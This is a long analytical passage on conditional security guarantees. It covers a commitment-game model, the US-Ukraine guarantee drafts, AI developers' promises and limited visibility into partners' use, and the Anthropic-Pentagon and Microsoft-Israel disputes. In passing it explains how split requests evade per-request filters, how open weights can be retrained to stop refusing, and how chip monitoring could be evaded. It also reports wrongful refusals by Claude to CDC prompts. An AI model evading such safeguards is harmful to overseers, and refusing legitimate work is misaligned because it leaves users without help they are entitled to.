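In the main example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, either with its navy or by diplomatic announcement. A country deciding on its own always does better by claiming only the disputed part. The table gives the payoffs from that choice and the average payoffs under an agreement both countries could make beforehand.

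| How the countries press their claims | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other makes an announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Under the agreement, each country secretly writes down what it would have done, and they reveal their choices together. They then carry out the plan they agreed in advance for that combination, which may include a public lottery. If one wrote "navy" and the other "announcement", both claim the whole passage, and the lottery decides which of them takes control with its navy. The country that wrote "navy" wins two-thirds of the time. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so the country that wrote "navy" averages 5 and the other averages 2. The total is higher than before because one country controls the whole passage.

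Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The countries therefore face the same choice as before on a more generous scale, and have no reason to choose differently. Whatever they would have done, neither is worse off on average. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last outcome, which does not fit their formula. An even chance of joint control and naval war gives the −4 it requires.)

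Outsiders can check the lottery and see whose ships sailed without knowing what either government was thinking. A guarantor and a partner could make simpler promises of the same kind. The partner might promise not to station missiles near the border, or to hold a recorded parliamentary vote before any raid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts and damage to reputation could enforce such promises, and think outside enforcement is nearly impossible without something to observe. They warn that some other commitments require outsiders to see into the decision-making process, which seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. One example is a promise that officers will ignore orders from the president's brother.

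A partner may have files which prove that its officers obey parliament but also reveal that half its brigades are short of men. It would like to show the files to the guarantor in return for support, but the guarantor could read them and then refuse. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton address this problem with devices that reveal a party's private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment, such as to reward a good result and not exploit what it learns. They prove that under certain conditions such devices let the parties reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

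The idea comes from work on computer programs that can read one another's code. A program can show what it will do by revealing its code, but a government has nothing equivalent to reveal. It can leave documents out of the file, and a later government can break the promise that persuaded the other side to disclose. The guarantor also keeps what it learns, such as which of its partner's brigades are weak. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical even for AI agents. It proposes instead that agents suggest actions and then choose whether to commit to the joint plan, which takes effect only if all of them commit. This avoids disclosing code but relies on an environment that forces everyone to carry out the plan, and no court can force a state to go to war for its partner.

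Governments could get part of the benefit from a trusted intermediary that reads the files and answers one agreed question, such as whether parliament approved every deployment. The partner would have to trust the intermediary with its secrets, and the guarantor would have to trust that the files were complete.

### The guarantees discussed for Ukraine

American negotiators have spent more than a year discussing a guarantee for Ukraine that would go further than the Budapest Memorandum. By early December 2026 they had not agreed on one.

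On 20 November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, gave President Zelensky a 28-point peace plan, which Axios published as *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025). Ukraine would lose the American guarantee if it invaded Russia or launched a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". Ukraine and Russia would also promise not to change the agreed territorial arrangements by force, and a breach would end any guarantee. The United States would receive compensation for the guarantee.

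A separate draft described the promise itself, modelled on NATO's Article 5. Axios' *Trump peace plan for Ukraine includes NATO-style security guarantee* (2025) gives the text, which covers a "significant, deliberate, and sustained armed attack" by Russia across the armistice line. The American president would then decide how to respond, with or without armed force. Under the two drafts together, a single Ukrainian missile could end the guarantee, although a single Russian one would probably not trigger it.

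The drafts also gave several bodies overlapping roles in judging compliance. The guarantee text provided for an assessment mechanism shared with NATO and Ukraine, and for a monitoring commission led by European countries. The 28-point plan added an American-Russian working group to promote compliance and a Peace Council, headed by Trump, to monitor and guarantee the whole agreement. Neither text specified whose view would prevail if these bodies disagreed about whether a missile had been fired "without cause".

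European governments quickly wrote a counter-proposal. It kept both the compensation and the loss of the guarantee if Ukraine invaded Russia, according to the Reuters text in Ukrinform's *Reuters publish full text of Europe's proposed peace plan for Ukraine*. Under the 20-point draft Zelensky presented in December, Ukraine would lose the guarantee if it invaded Russia or opened fire on Russian territory "without provocation", and the guarantee would take effect if Russia opened fire on Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2025). Zelensky said negotiators had crossed out the compensation clause for now, according to Babel's *Zelensky first reported a draft 20-point peace agreement*.

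The December wording treats the two sides more equally, but it may be harder to apply. Shells fired across a long front line are more common and harder to notice than a missile hitting Moscow. Under the draft, unmanned systems in space would monitor the line. They might detect a column of tanks but not show who fired the first mortar round, and Russia could fake a Ukrainian attack. The guarantee also depends on what counts as "Russian territory". The November plan would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian, so Russia could have argued that Ukrainian fire into Donetsk ended the guarantee.

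Negotiators also disagreed about how long the promise should last. The November draft offered ten years, renewable by mutual agreement, and either side could refuse to renew for any reason. Russia waited eight years between seizing Crimea and launching its full-scale invasion, so it could plausibly wait out a ten-year guarantee. By January 2026 the proposed term was 15 years with a possible extension, while Zelensky had asked Trump for up to 50, according to *US to promise Ukraine support to counter new Russian attacks*, a Bloomberg report in The Spokesman-Review.

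The January talks in Paris produced a draft under which the United States would support a European-led force in Ukraine with intelligence and logistics, and back it if it were attacked. In February, Ukrainian foreign minister Andrii Sybiha told Reuters that Washington was ready to have Congress ratify the guarantees but would not station troops in Ukraine (Gazeta.ru, *«США должны быть с нами»*, 2026).

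Nine months later the basic terms were still unsettled. In Berlin on 19 November 2026, Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy and son-in-law, said that Trump was open to an "Article Five-like" guarantee if it was in America's interest and part of a broader security package. Kushner added that Russia had become comfortable with the idea, according to *Trump ‘open’ to extending NATO mutual defence-type clause to Ukraine, says Kushner* in The Straits Times. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine totally unacceptable, according to *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times.

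Kushner published fuller terms on 22 November, and Antena 3's *Jared Kushner anunță că Trump e dispus să ofere Ucrainei garanții* reproduces the English text. Trump would approve a guarantee, subject to Congress, only if he believed that it "clearly served America's national interests" and that wider security arrangements made it "highly unlikely" that anyone would ever invoke it. The United States would have to settle the guarantee together with a post-war security order for Europe, which it would discuss with Ukraine, its European partners and Russia. Ukraine would also need reforms to strengthen its institutions.

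| Term | Where it appears | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine must not invade Russia | Drafts of November and December 2025 | Conduct |
| Ukraine must not fire a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause" | November 2025 | Conduct |
| Ukraine must not open fire on Russian territory "without provocation" | December 2025 | Conduct |
| Neither side may change the territorial arrangements by force | November 2025 | Conduct |
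| Ukraine must hold elections within 100 days | November 2025 | Governance, but the guarantee does not explicitly depend on it |
| Ukraine must strengthen its institutions | Kushner, November 2026 | Governance, with no stated test or penalty |
| The United States must receive compensation | November 2025, crossed out in December | Guarantor's interest |
| Trump must believe that the guarantee serves American interests | Kushner, November 2026 | Guarantor's interest |
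| The guarantee must be highly unlikely to be invoked | Kushner, November 2026 | Guarantor's interest |
| The guarantee must fit a wider European security order | Kushner, November 2026 | Guarantor's interest |

All the clauses that would explicitly void the guarantee concern Ukraine's conduct. The European Union sets the most detailed governance conditions, which apply to its money and to Ukraine's membership application. This arrangement resembles a core guarantee with conditional extras, except that different guarantors provide the core and the extras. The reported American threat over refinery strikes suggests that the core could still become subject to new conditions.

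Ukraine could have met the demand for compensation by paying, but the other three terms of interest don't specify anything it could do to meet them. If the guarantee depends on what Trump thinks is good for the United States, a well-governed Ukraine and a badly governed one may have the same chance of getting it. If so, s equals f in the model, and the guarantee gives the rulers no reason to govern well. They would do better to offer minerals or some other favour, though they could not know how much would be enough.

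The guarantee must be unlikely to be invoked, and that depends mainly on Russia. If Russia keeps threatening Ukraine, invocation looks more likely and the United States has a reason to refuse the guarantee, so the protection is hardest to get when Ukraine needs it most. Kushner might reply that a strong guarantee deters attacks, making its use unlikely. The crisis game works this way, but his statement relies on "broader security arrangements", which include arrangements with Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the approval process could considerably delay or prevent the guarantees, according to h.ua's *США запропонували складний процес затвердження гарантій безпеки для України* (2026). The institute treats Russian approval as a requirement, whereas Kushner wrote only of seeking a common understanding with Russia.

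Every guarantor considers its own interests before it signs, and the US Senate would do so with any treaty. This does less harm if it ends at signature, because the partner then knows what it has to do to keep the guarantee. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States would consider its interests again after an attack, when the president chose the response, and after ten years, when it decided whether to renew.

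Zelensky said on 30 November 2026, after meeting NATO's top commander in Europe, that the guarantees were becoming more concrete. But The Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says* reports that he had not yet seen written commitments to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and that American negotiators had ruled out troops and bases there. Some Europeans fear that vague American promises to Ukraine could weaken confidence in NATO's Article 5, according to 15min's *„Politico“: JAV pateikė Ukrainai pasiūlymą, bet jis patiko ne visiems*.

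## What an AI developer promises its partners and what it can check

An AI developer also must decide what to promise partners whose governance it cannot verify, such as a hospital, a ministry or a software company that builds on its models. It makes most of these promises in standard contracts and on web pages. Two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models), publish many of theirs.

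### What developers promise

A customer mainly needs the model to keep working, but the developer promises little about this. A contract under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has no end date, but Anthropic can end it for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer has followed every rule. It can end the contract at once if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. It can also suspend service if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, that someone is attacking its systems, or that serving the customer would cost it materially more. It promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

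Developers give somewhat more notice before they retire a particular model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and the company now gives little more than that. On 23 November 2026 it told developers using Claude Opus 4.5 that the model would stop working 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. A developer can change such a promise without its customers' consent. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each model would be available until a stated date at least a year after launch. The current list still gives dates about a year after launch for new models, but labels them tentative.

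OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4.1, which looks like a general model, and it does not explain the difference in its list.

A developer can often fix a security flaw in a hosted service simply by changing the software on its own servers. A flaw in the model itself is harder to fix. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A partner that runs its own copy therefore has to test and install the new model to get the fix.

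Developers also give selected partners early access to models with strong hacking ability, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for cyber defence. It briefed senior American officials before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a similar scheme, Daybreak, with two tiers for approved defenders. This promise is the one most clearly directed against an adversary, but it is also one of the least secure, because both companies choose whom to admit and the models can be short-lived. Anthropic marked the preview version of Mythos for retirement two months after announcing Glasswing, although newer versions have followed.

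Legal indemnity is the closest counterpart to a defence pact, because the developer promises to defend the partner against lawsuits from third parties. If a third party claims that Claude's output or training data infringed its intellectual property, Anthropic will defend a paying customer and pay any damages the court awards. Anthropic usually caps its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but that cap does not apply to these claims.

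OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise, which excludes early-access and beta services. Neither company will help a customer that knew, or should have known, that it was infringing someone's rights, and OpenAI also will not help one that switched off the relevant safety features. These exclusions limit moral hazard, since customers would have less reason to avoid infringement if the developer paid for it.

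Under the EU AI Act, developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union must also provide documentation to the companies that build on them. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet this duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories keep a file on each model for ten years, covering its technical design, approved uses, training data and energy use, among other things. When a downstream provider asks for documentation it needs, signatories have 14 days to supply it unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

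The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The duty does not depend on how the downstream provider behaves or governs itself. The Code does less to ensure that partners hear about incidents. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, but a company that builds on the model may not find out until later.

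### Conditions on conduct and on governance

Most of the conditions on ordinary customers concern their conduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to design weapons, track people without their consent or decide whom the police should arrest, however well governed the customer is. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow, limit or suspend the customer's access, or end the contract. An earlier services agreement from OpenAI also bans unlawful use and breaches of OpenAI's policies. Both companies forbid customers to build competing models, which protects the developer's business.

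Some rules on use are also small governance conditions. A bank that uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan must have the recommendation reviewed by a qualified person who has the authority to change it. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. These rules settle who decides and who can stop a harmful action, and a guarantor asks the same questions about a partner's army. But each rule covers a single use, not the whole organisation.

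Anthropic considers governance more broadly when a government wants looser limits than other customers have. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists the factors the company weighs, including the agency's legal authorities, its safeguards against misuse and mistakes, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the degree of "independent and democratic oversight". Anthropic can therefore treat two intelligence agencies differently because a parliament supervises only one of them. It does not publish a minimum standard or say how much each factor counts. It can read the laws that govern an agency but, as with any partner, cannot tell from them whether officials comply.

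This arrangement resembles a core guarantee with conditional extras, because ordinary access depends mainly on conduct and the exceptions depend on governance. Vetted-access programmes similarly combine a check on who the customer is with a condition on what it does. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let approved customers use Claude with adjusted safeguards for work that could also be dangerous. OpenAI's Daybreak admits approved defenders and limits them to explicitly authorised engagements.

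A stricter governance condition can exclude a partner altogether. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's regional limits to organisations subject to control from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. The condition concerns the government a company answers to more than the company's own management, because Anthropic reasons that an authoritarian government can force companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services, whatever their managers want.

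Ownership is easier to check than control, but it is an imperfect guide to it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 45% of a firm in Singapore and has a private agreement that lets it choose the chief executive. The firm passes the 50% test. The wider rule on control covers it, but Anthropic can apply that rule only if it knows about the agreement. A firm that is 51% Chinese-owned would fail the 50% test even if it had an independent board that would refuse improper requests.

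A developer needs identity checks to enforce its other conditions, although the checks themselves don't cover conduct or governance. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign users from two new Anthropic models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone. (Both are now available again.) A guarantor that cannot test whether partners meet a condition must accept or reject all of them. The identity checks Anthropic then planned did not apply to business customers, but those customers have to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude.

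| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as weapons design or surveillance | Conduct |
| Ban on building competing models | Conduct, to protect the developer's business |
| Human review of high-risk decisions | Governance, but only of a particular use |
| Looser limits for some government agencies | Governance, including outside oversight |
| Regional and ownership limits | Governance, judged by which state can control the customer |
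| Identity checks | Neither, but they help to enforce the other conditions |
| Vetted access to cyber or biology tools | Mostly identity and conduct |

### What the developer can see

A developer learns most when customers use its own interface. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect in real time activity Anthropic considers harmful, and they can sometimes intervene. But the developer sees only what passes through the model. If a customer asks Claude to sort a list of addresses by neighbourhood, the request looks the same whether the customer is planning a vaccination campaign or a round of arrests. When a customer builds its own product on Claude, Anthropic may also know little about who is using it.

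Automatic safeguards also make mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so the refusals were probably wrongful failures of the kind that lowers s. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation.

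Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, and may see much less of how customers who buy this way use them. Under its terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of a customer's use but not the content. A developer might ask about a tenfold rise in a ministry's traffic, but could not tell from such data whether the ministry was translating tax forms or reading private messages.

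Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep requests and answers after it has processed them. It may still run automatic checks while the model is answering, but it can't review them later. This makes it easier to hide a forbidden task by splitting it across several requests. Twenty requests that each look harmless could together produce a list of protesters' home addresses. An analyst with logs might connect them, while a filter that examined each request separately could pass them all.

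Anthropic has even less visibility with Claude Gov, a set of models it built for national security users. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The fullest public account is an August 2026 court order in Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Software in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but Anthropic cannot read them. The software also cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. Anthropic does not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once it is in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

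Anthropic had an interest in describing its powers this way, because the government had accused it of being able to disable its models during a war. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". But the government offered no evidence for the accusation and largely abandoned it, so the description is probably accurate.

In this arrangement the partner, the Pentagon, inspects the guarantor, Anthropic. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

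A condition that the developer cannot check may still influence officials who take contracts seriously, but it does little to deter the rest. Suppose that well-behaved agencies always keep their access (s = 100%), and that one violation in twenty becomes public, perhaps through a leak, and the violator loses its access (f = 95%). Access then has to be worth 20 times as much as the violation to deter it. If half of all violations became public, access would only have to be worth twice as much.

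Developers have the least control over models whose weights they publish. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer sees none of this use and cannot withdraw the model. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer has to learn of a violation from someone else.

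| How the partner gets the model | What the developer can see | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface, with logs | Requests and answers, now and later | Block requests, or suspend the customer |
| Cloud company | Possibly only the volume of use | Ask the customer or the cloud company to explain, or end access |
| Zero-retention contract | Requests only while the model is answering, if the contract allows checks | Block requests, but not investigate old ones |
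| Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Invoke the contract, or withhold the next model |
| Published weights | Nothing | Invoke the licence, if it learns of the violation |

### What technical checks could add

A developer that is not allowed to read a partner's prompts could still get some evidence from the partner's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a proposed device that would produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip had done and would do. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Aarne and Petrie have agreements between states in mind, but a developer and a ministry could in principle use the same technology.

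Such a device could help establish where a chip is. If the chip answers a signal from a known server within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. The device could also record a mathematical fingerprint of each program the chip ran and sign the record with a secret key. A developer could then confirm that a ministry had run the approved model, with the monitoring software switched on, and had not retrained it. Anthropic cannot currently confirm this for Claude Gov from its own records.

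The device might also report only the number of prompts that received a high risk score, but this number would be hard to interpret. Suppose a ministry sends a million prompts a month, and the software flags 90% of forbidden prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones. A ministry that obeyed the rules would produce about 1,000 flags, and one that sent 100 forbidden prompts would produce about 1,090. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few per cent of its true value, which would be difficult without reading any of the ministry's prompts.

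Both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for high-stakes international use, and that even an open design could contain a subtle backdoor. If two blocs of countries distrusted each other, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. In their illustration, this would increase the cost, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

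They also warn that one bloc could restrict another's chips through flaws deliberately built into the mechanism that licenses chips to operate. A military customer would have the same worry about a device its supplier designed. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this kind of control over Claude, so it would be unlikely to accept a chip that might really give a supplier that control.

A partner could also evade the checks by tampering with the chips in a known data centre or moving some to a secret one. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, but accept that small amounts of computing power would probably escape it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster equivalent to about eight high-end chips. A partner with a copy of a fairly small model could run it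 on a cluster of that size.

Even a perfect device would not reveal who gave an order or whether it was lawful. Suppose the signed record shows that an approved model analysed 4,000 photographs in a ministry's data centre. The computation is the same whether a judge authorised a search for a kidnapped child or the president's brother wanted the names of people at a protest. The developer could ask for the judge's warrant, but the chip could confirm only that someone had supplied a file, not that the judge was independent.

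People are better placed to answer such questions. Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and written statements from five or more employees in different divisions. Scher also suggests resident auditors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor inside a ministry could ask who requested the 4,000 photographs and compare the answer with the paperwork. But few intelligence agencies would admit a foreign company's auditor, and even a well-governed agency would have good reasons to refuse.

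### Where the comparison with defence pacts holds and fails

Developers, like states, can check a partner's particular acts more easily than how it governs itself, and they deal with partners that have honest reasons for secrecy. The arithmetic of pass rates and incentives therefore applies to developers too. The crisis game applies less well, because most of a developer's promises do not deter anyone from attacking the partner.

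A developer can usually withdraw faster than a state and loses less by doing so. A NATO member has to give a year's notice to leave, while Anthropic can suspend a customer the same day and often loses little more than the fees. A developer's threat to withdraw is therefore easier to believe, though less so when the customer is as large as the Pentagon, whose 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. Withdrawal also has much less effect when the partner already has the model. Anthropic can refuse to supply the next version of Claude Gov, but it cannot switch off the current one. A partner without new models might still fall behind soon, since Anthropic has released three versions of its Claude Fable model since June 2026.

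An AI developer has no embassies, spy satellites or arms inspectors. Anthropic's right to ask its commercial customers for information is useful, but the customers write the answers, much as Ukrainian units reported their own missile stocks.

A developer must also obey the government of the country where it operates. When Anthropic withdrew its two new models in June 2026, it was not responding to customers breaking a condition. A foreign ministry that builds on an American model therefore has to worry that Washington, as well as the developer, could abandon it. If the partner is the developer's own government, it can also threaten to punish or compel the developer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

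Most developers also have competitors. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A rival offer weakens a developer's conditions just as it weakens a guarantor's, and AI models are often closer substitutes than military protectors. If a partner values one model at 10 and a competitor's at 9, it loses only 1 by switching, so it would commit a violation worth 2 even if the developer were certain to catch it.

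## Two cases of AI suppliers enforcing limits on military customers

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to Israel's defence ministry. In 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. Both suppliers set conditions on their customer's conduct but could see little of it.

### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

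Microsoft sold software, Azure cloud storage and AI services such as translation to the ministry on ordinary commercial terms. Those terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its AI code of conduct also requires human oversight and access controls, which are small governance conditions.

In the spring of 2025, Microsoft employees and members of the public worried about media reports that the Israeli military was using the company's products to target people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded with the results of a review, for which the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed anyone or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers,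 or see into the ministry's government cloud, which ran on other companies' services.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Its sources included people outside Microsoft who knew about the project. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the report had raised "additional and precise allegations".

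Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not opened any of the ministry's content, because it promises all its customers privacy. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of The Guardian's account by showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get.

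Business records of this kind are weak evidence without a lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of large military customers store intercepted calls in bulk, and that 80% of those customers and 20% of the others use unusual amounts of foreign storage. A customer with unusual storage has only a 17% chance of storing intercepted calls in bulk. If a detailed news report has already raised the chance from 5% to 50%, the unusual storage raises it to 80%. Microsoft's first review may have missed the problem partly for this reason, and partly because it was prompted by concerns about targeting and harm in Gaza, not stored phone calls.

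Even the second review did not publicly establish a breach. While it was still under way, Smith said only that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report and was disabling the services to make sure nobody used them for mass surveillance. Microsoft acted on a strong suspicion, which seems reasonable when the supplier has promised not to look at the evidence that would show whether there was a breach.

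The ministry had seven weeks between the article and the shutdown. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it. Microsoft also kept the rest of its business with Israel, including cybersecurity work.

Microsoft had more control over the emergency support it gave the Israeli government to help rescue hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It considered each request individually and refused some. A supplier can review a few unusual requests this way, but not everything a ministry stores on its cloud.

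### The limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its ordinary one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would select and attack people without human control.

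In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's reasons using emails between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not be enough. The reliability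 argument will weaken if models become more dependable, but better models will strengthen the surveillance argument because they can make sense of more people's data.

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other suppliers as well as Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth nevertheless accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

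As an example of how such a veto might work, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can plan around a fixed prohibition more easily than around a call that the company might not answer or a request it might refuse.

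Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This is the customer's version of the fear of abandonment, and it can arise even if the supplier has no bad motives.

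### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

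Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the exclusion under two different laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Negotiations had not quite ended, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

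Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures in the case before her. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

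### The district court ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the law in her case, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this means covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. The department argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements suggested it might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing in the record to support this.

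After largely abandoning its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, the department argued that the company could hide changes in a new model before delivering it. Lin answered that the department tests each model before using it, and that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing. The only difference was that Anthropic had questioned the department and explained its refusal in public.

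She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted limits on Claude's use for two years, praised the model and given the company a high-level security clearance.

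Lin ruled that the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and let it respond before acting. Anthropic could then have explained how Claude works, which would have corrected the main error in Michael's memo. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees discussed none. Government lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority to ban all dealings between contractors and Anthropic.

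The court cancelled the measures and issued an injunction against them. It did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

### The appeals court ruling of 25 September

The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the exclusion two to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning any harm.

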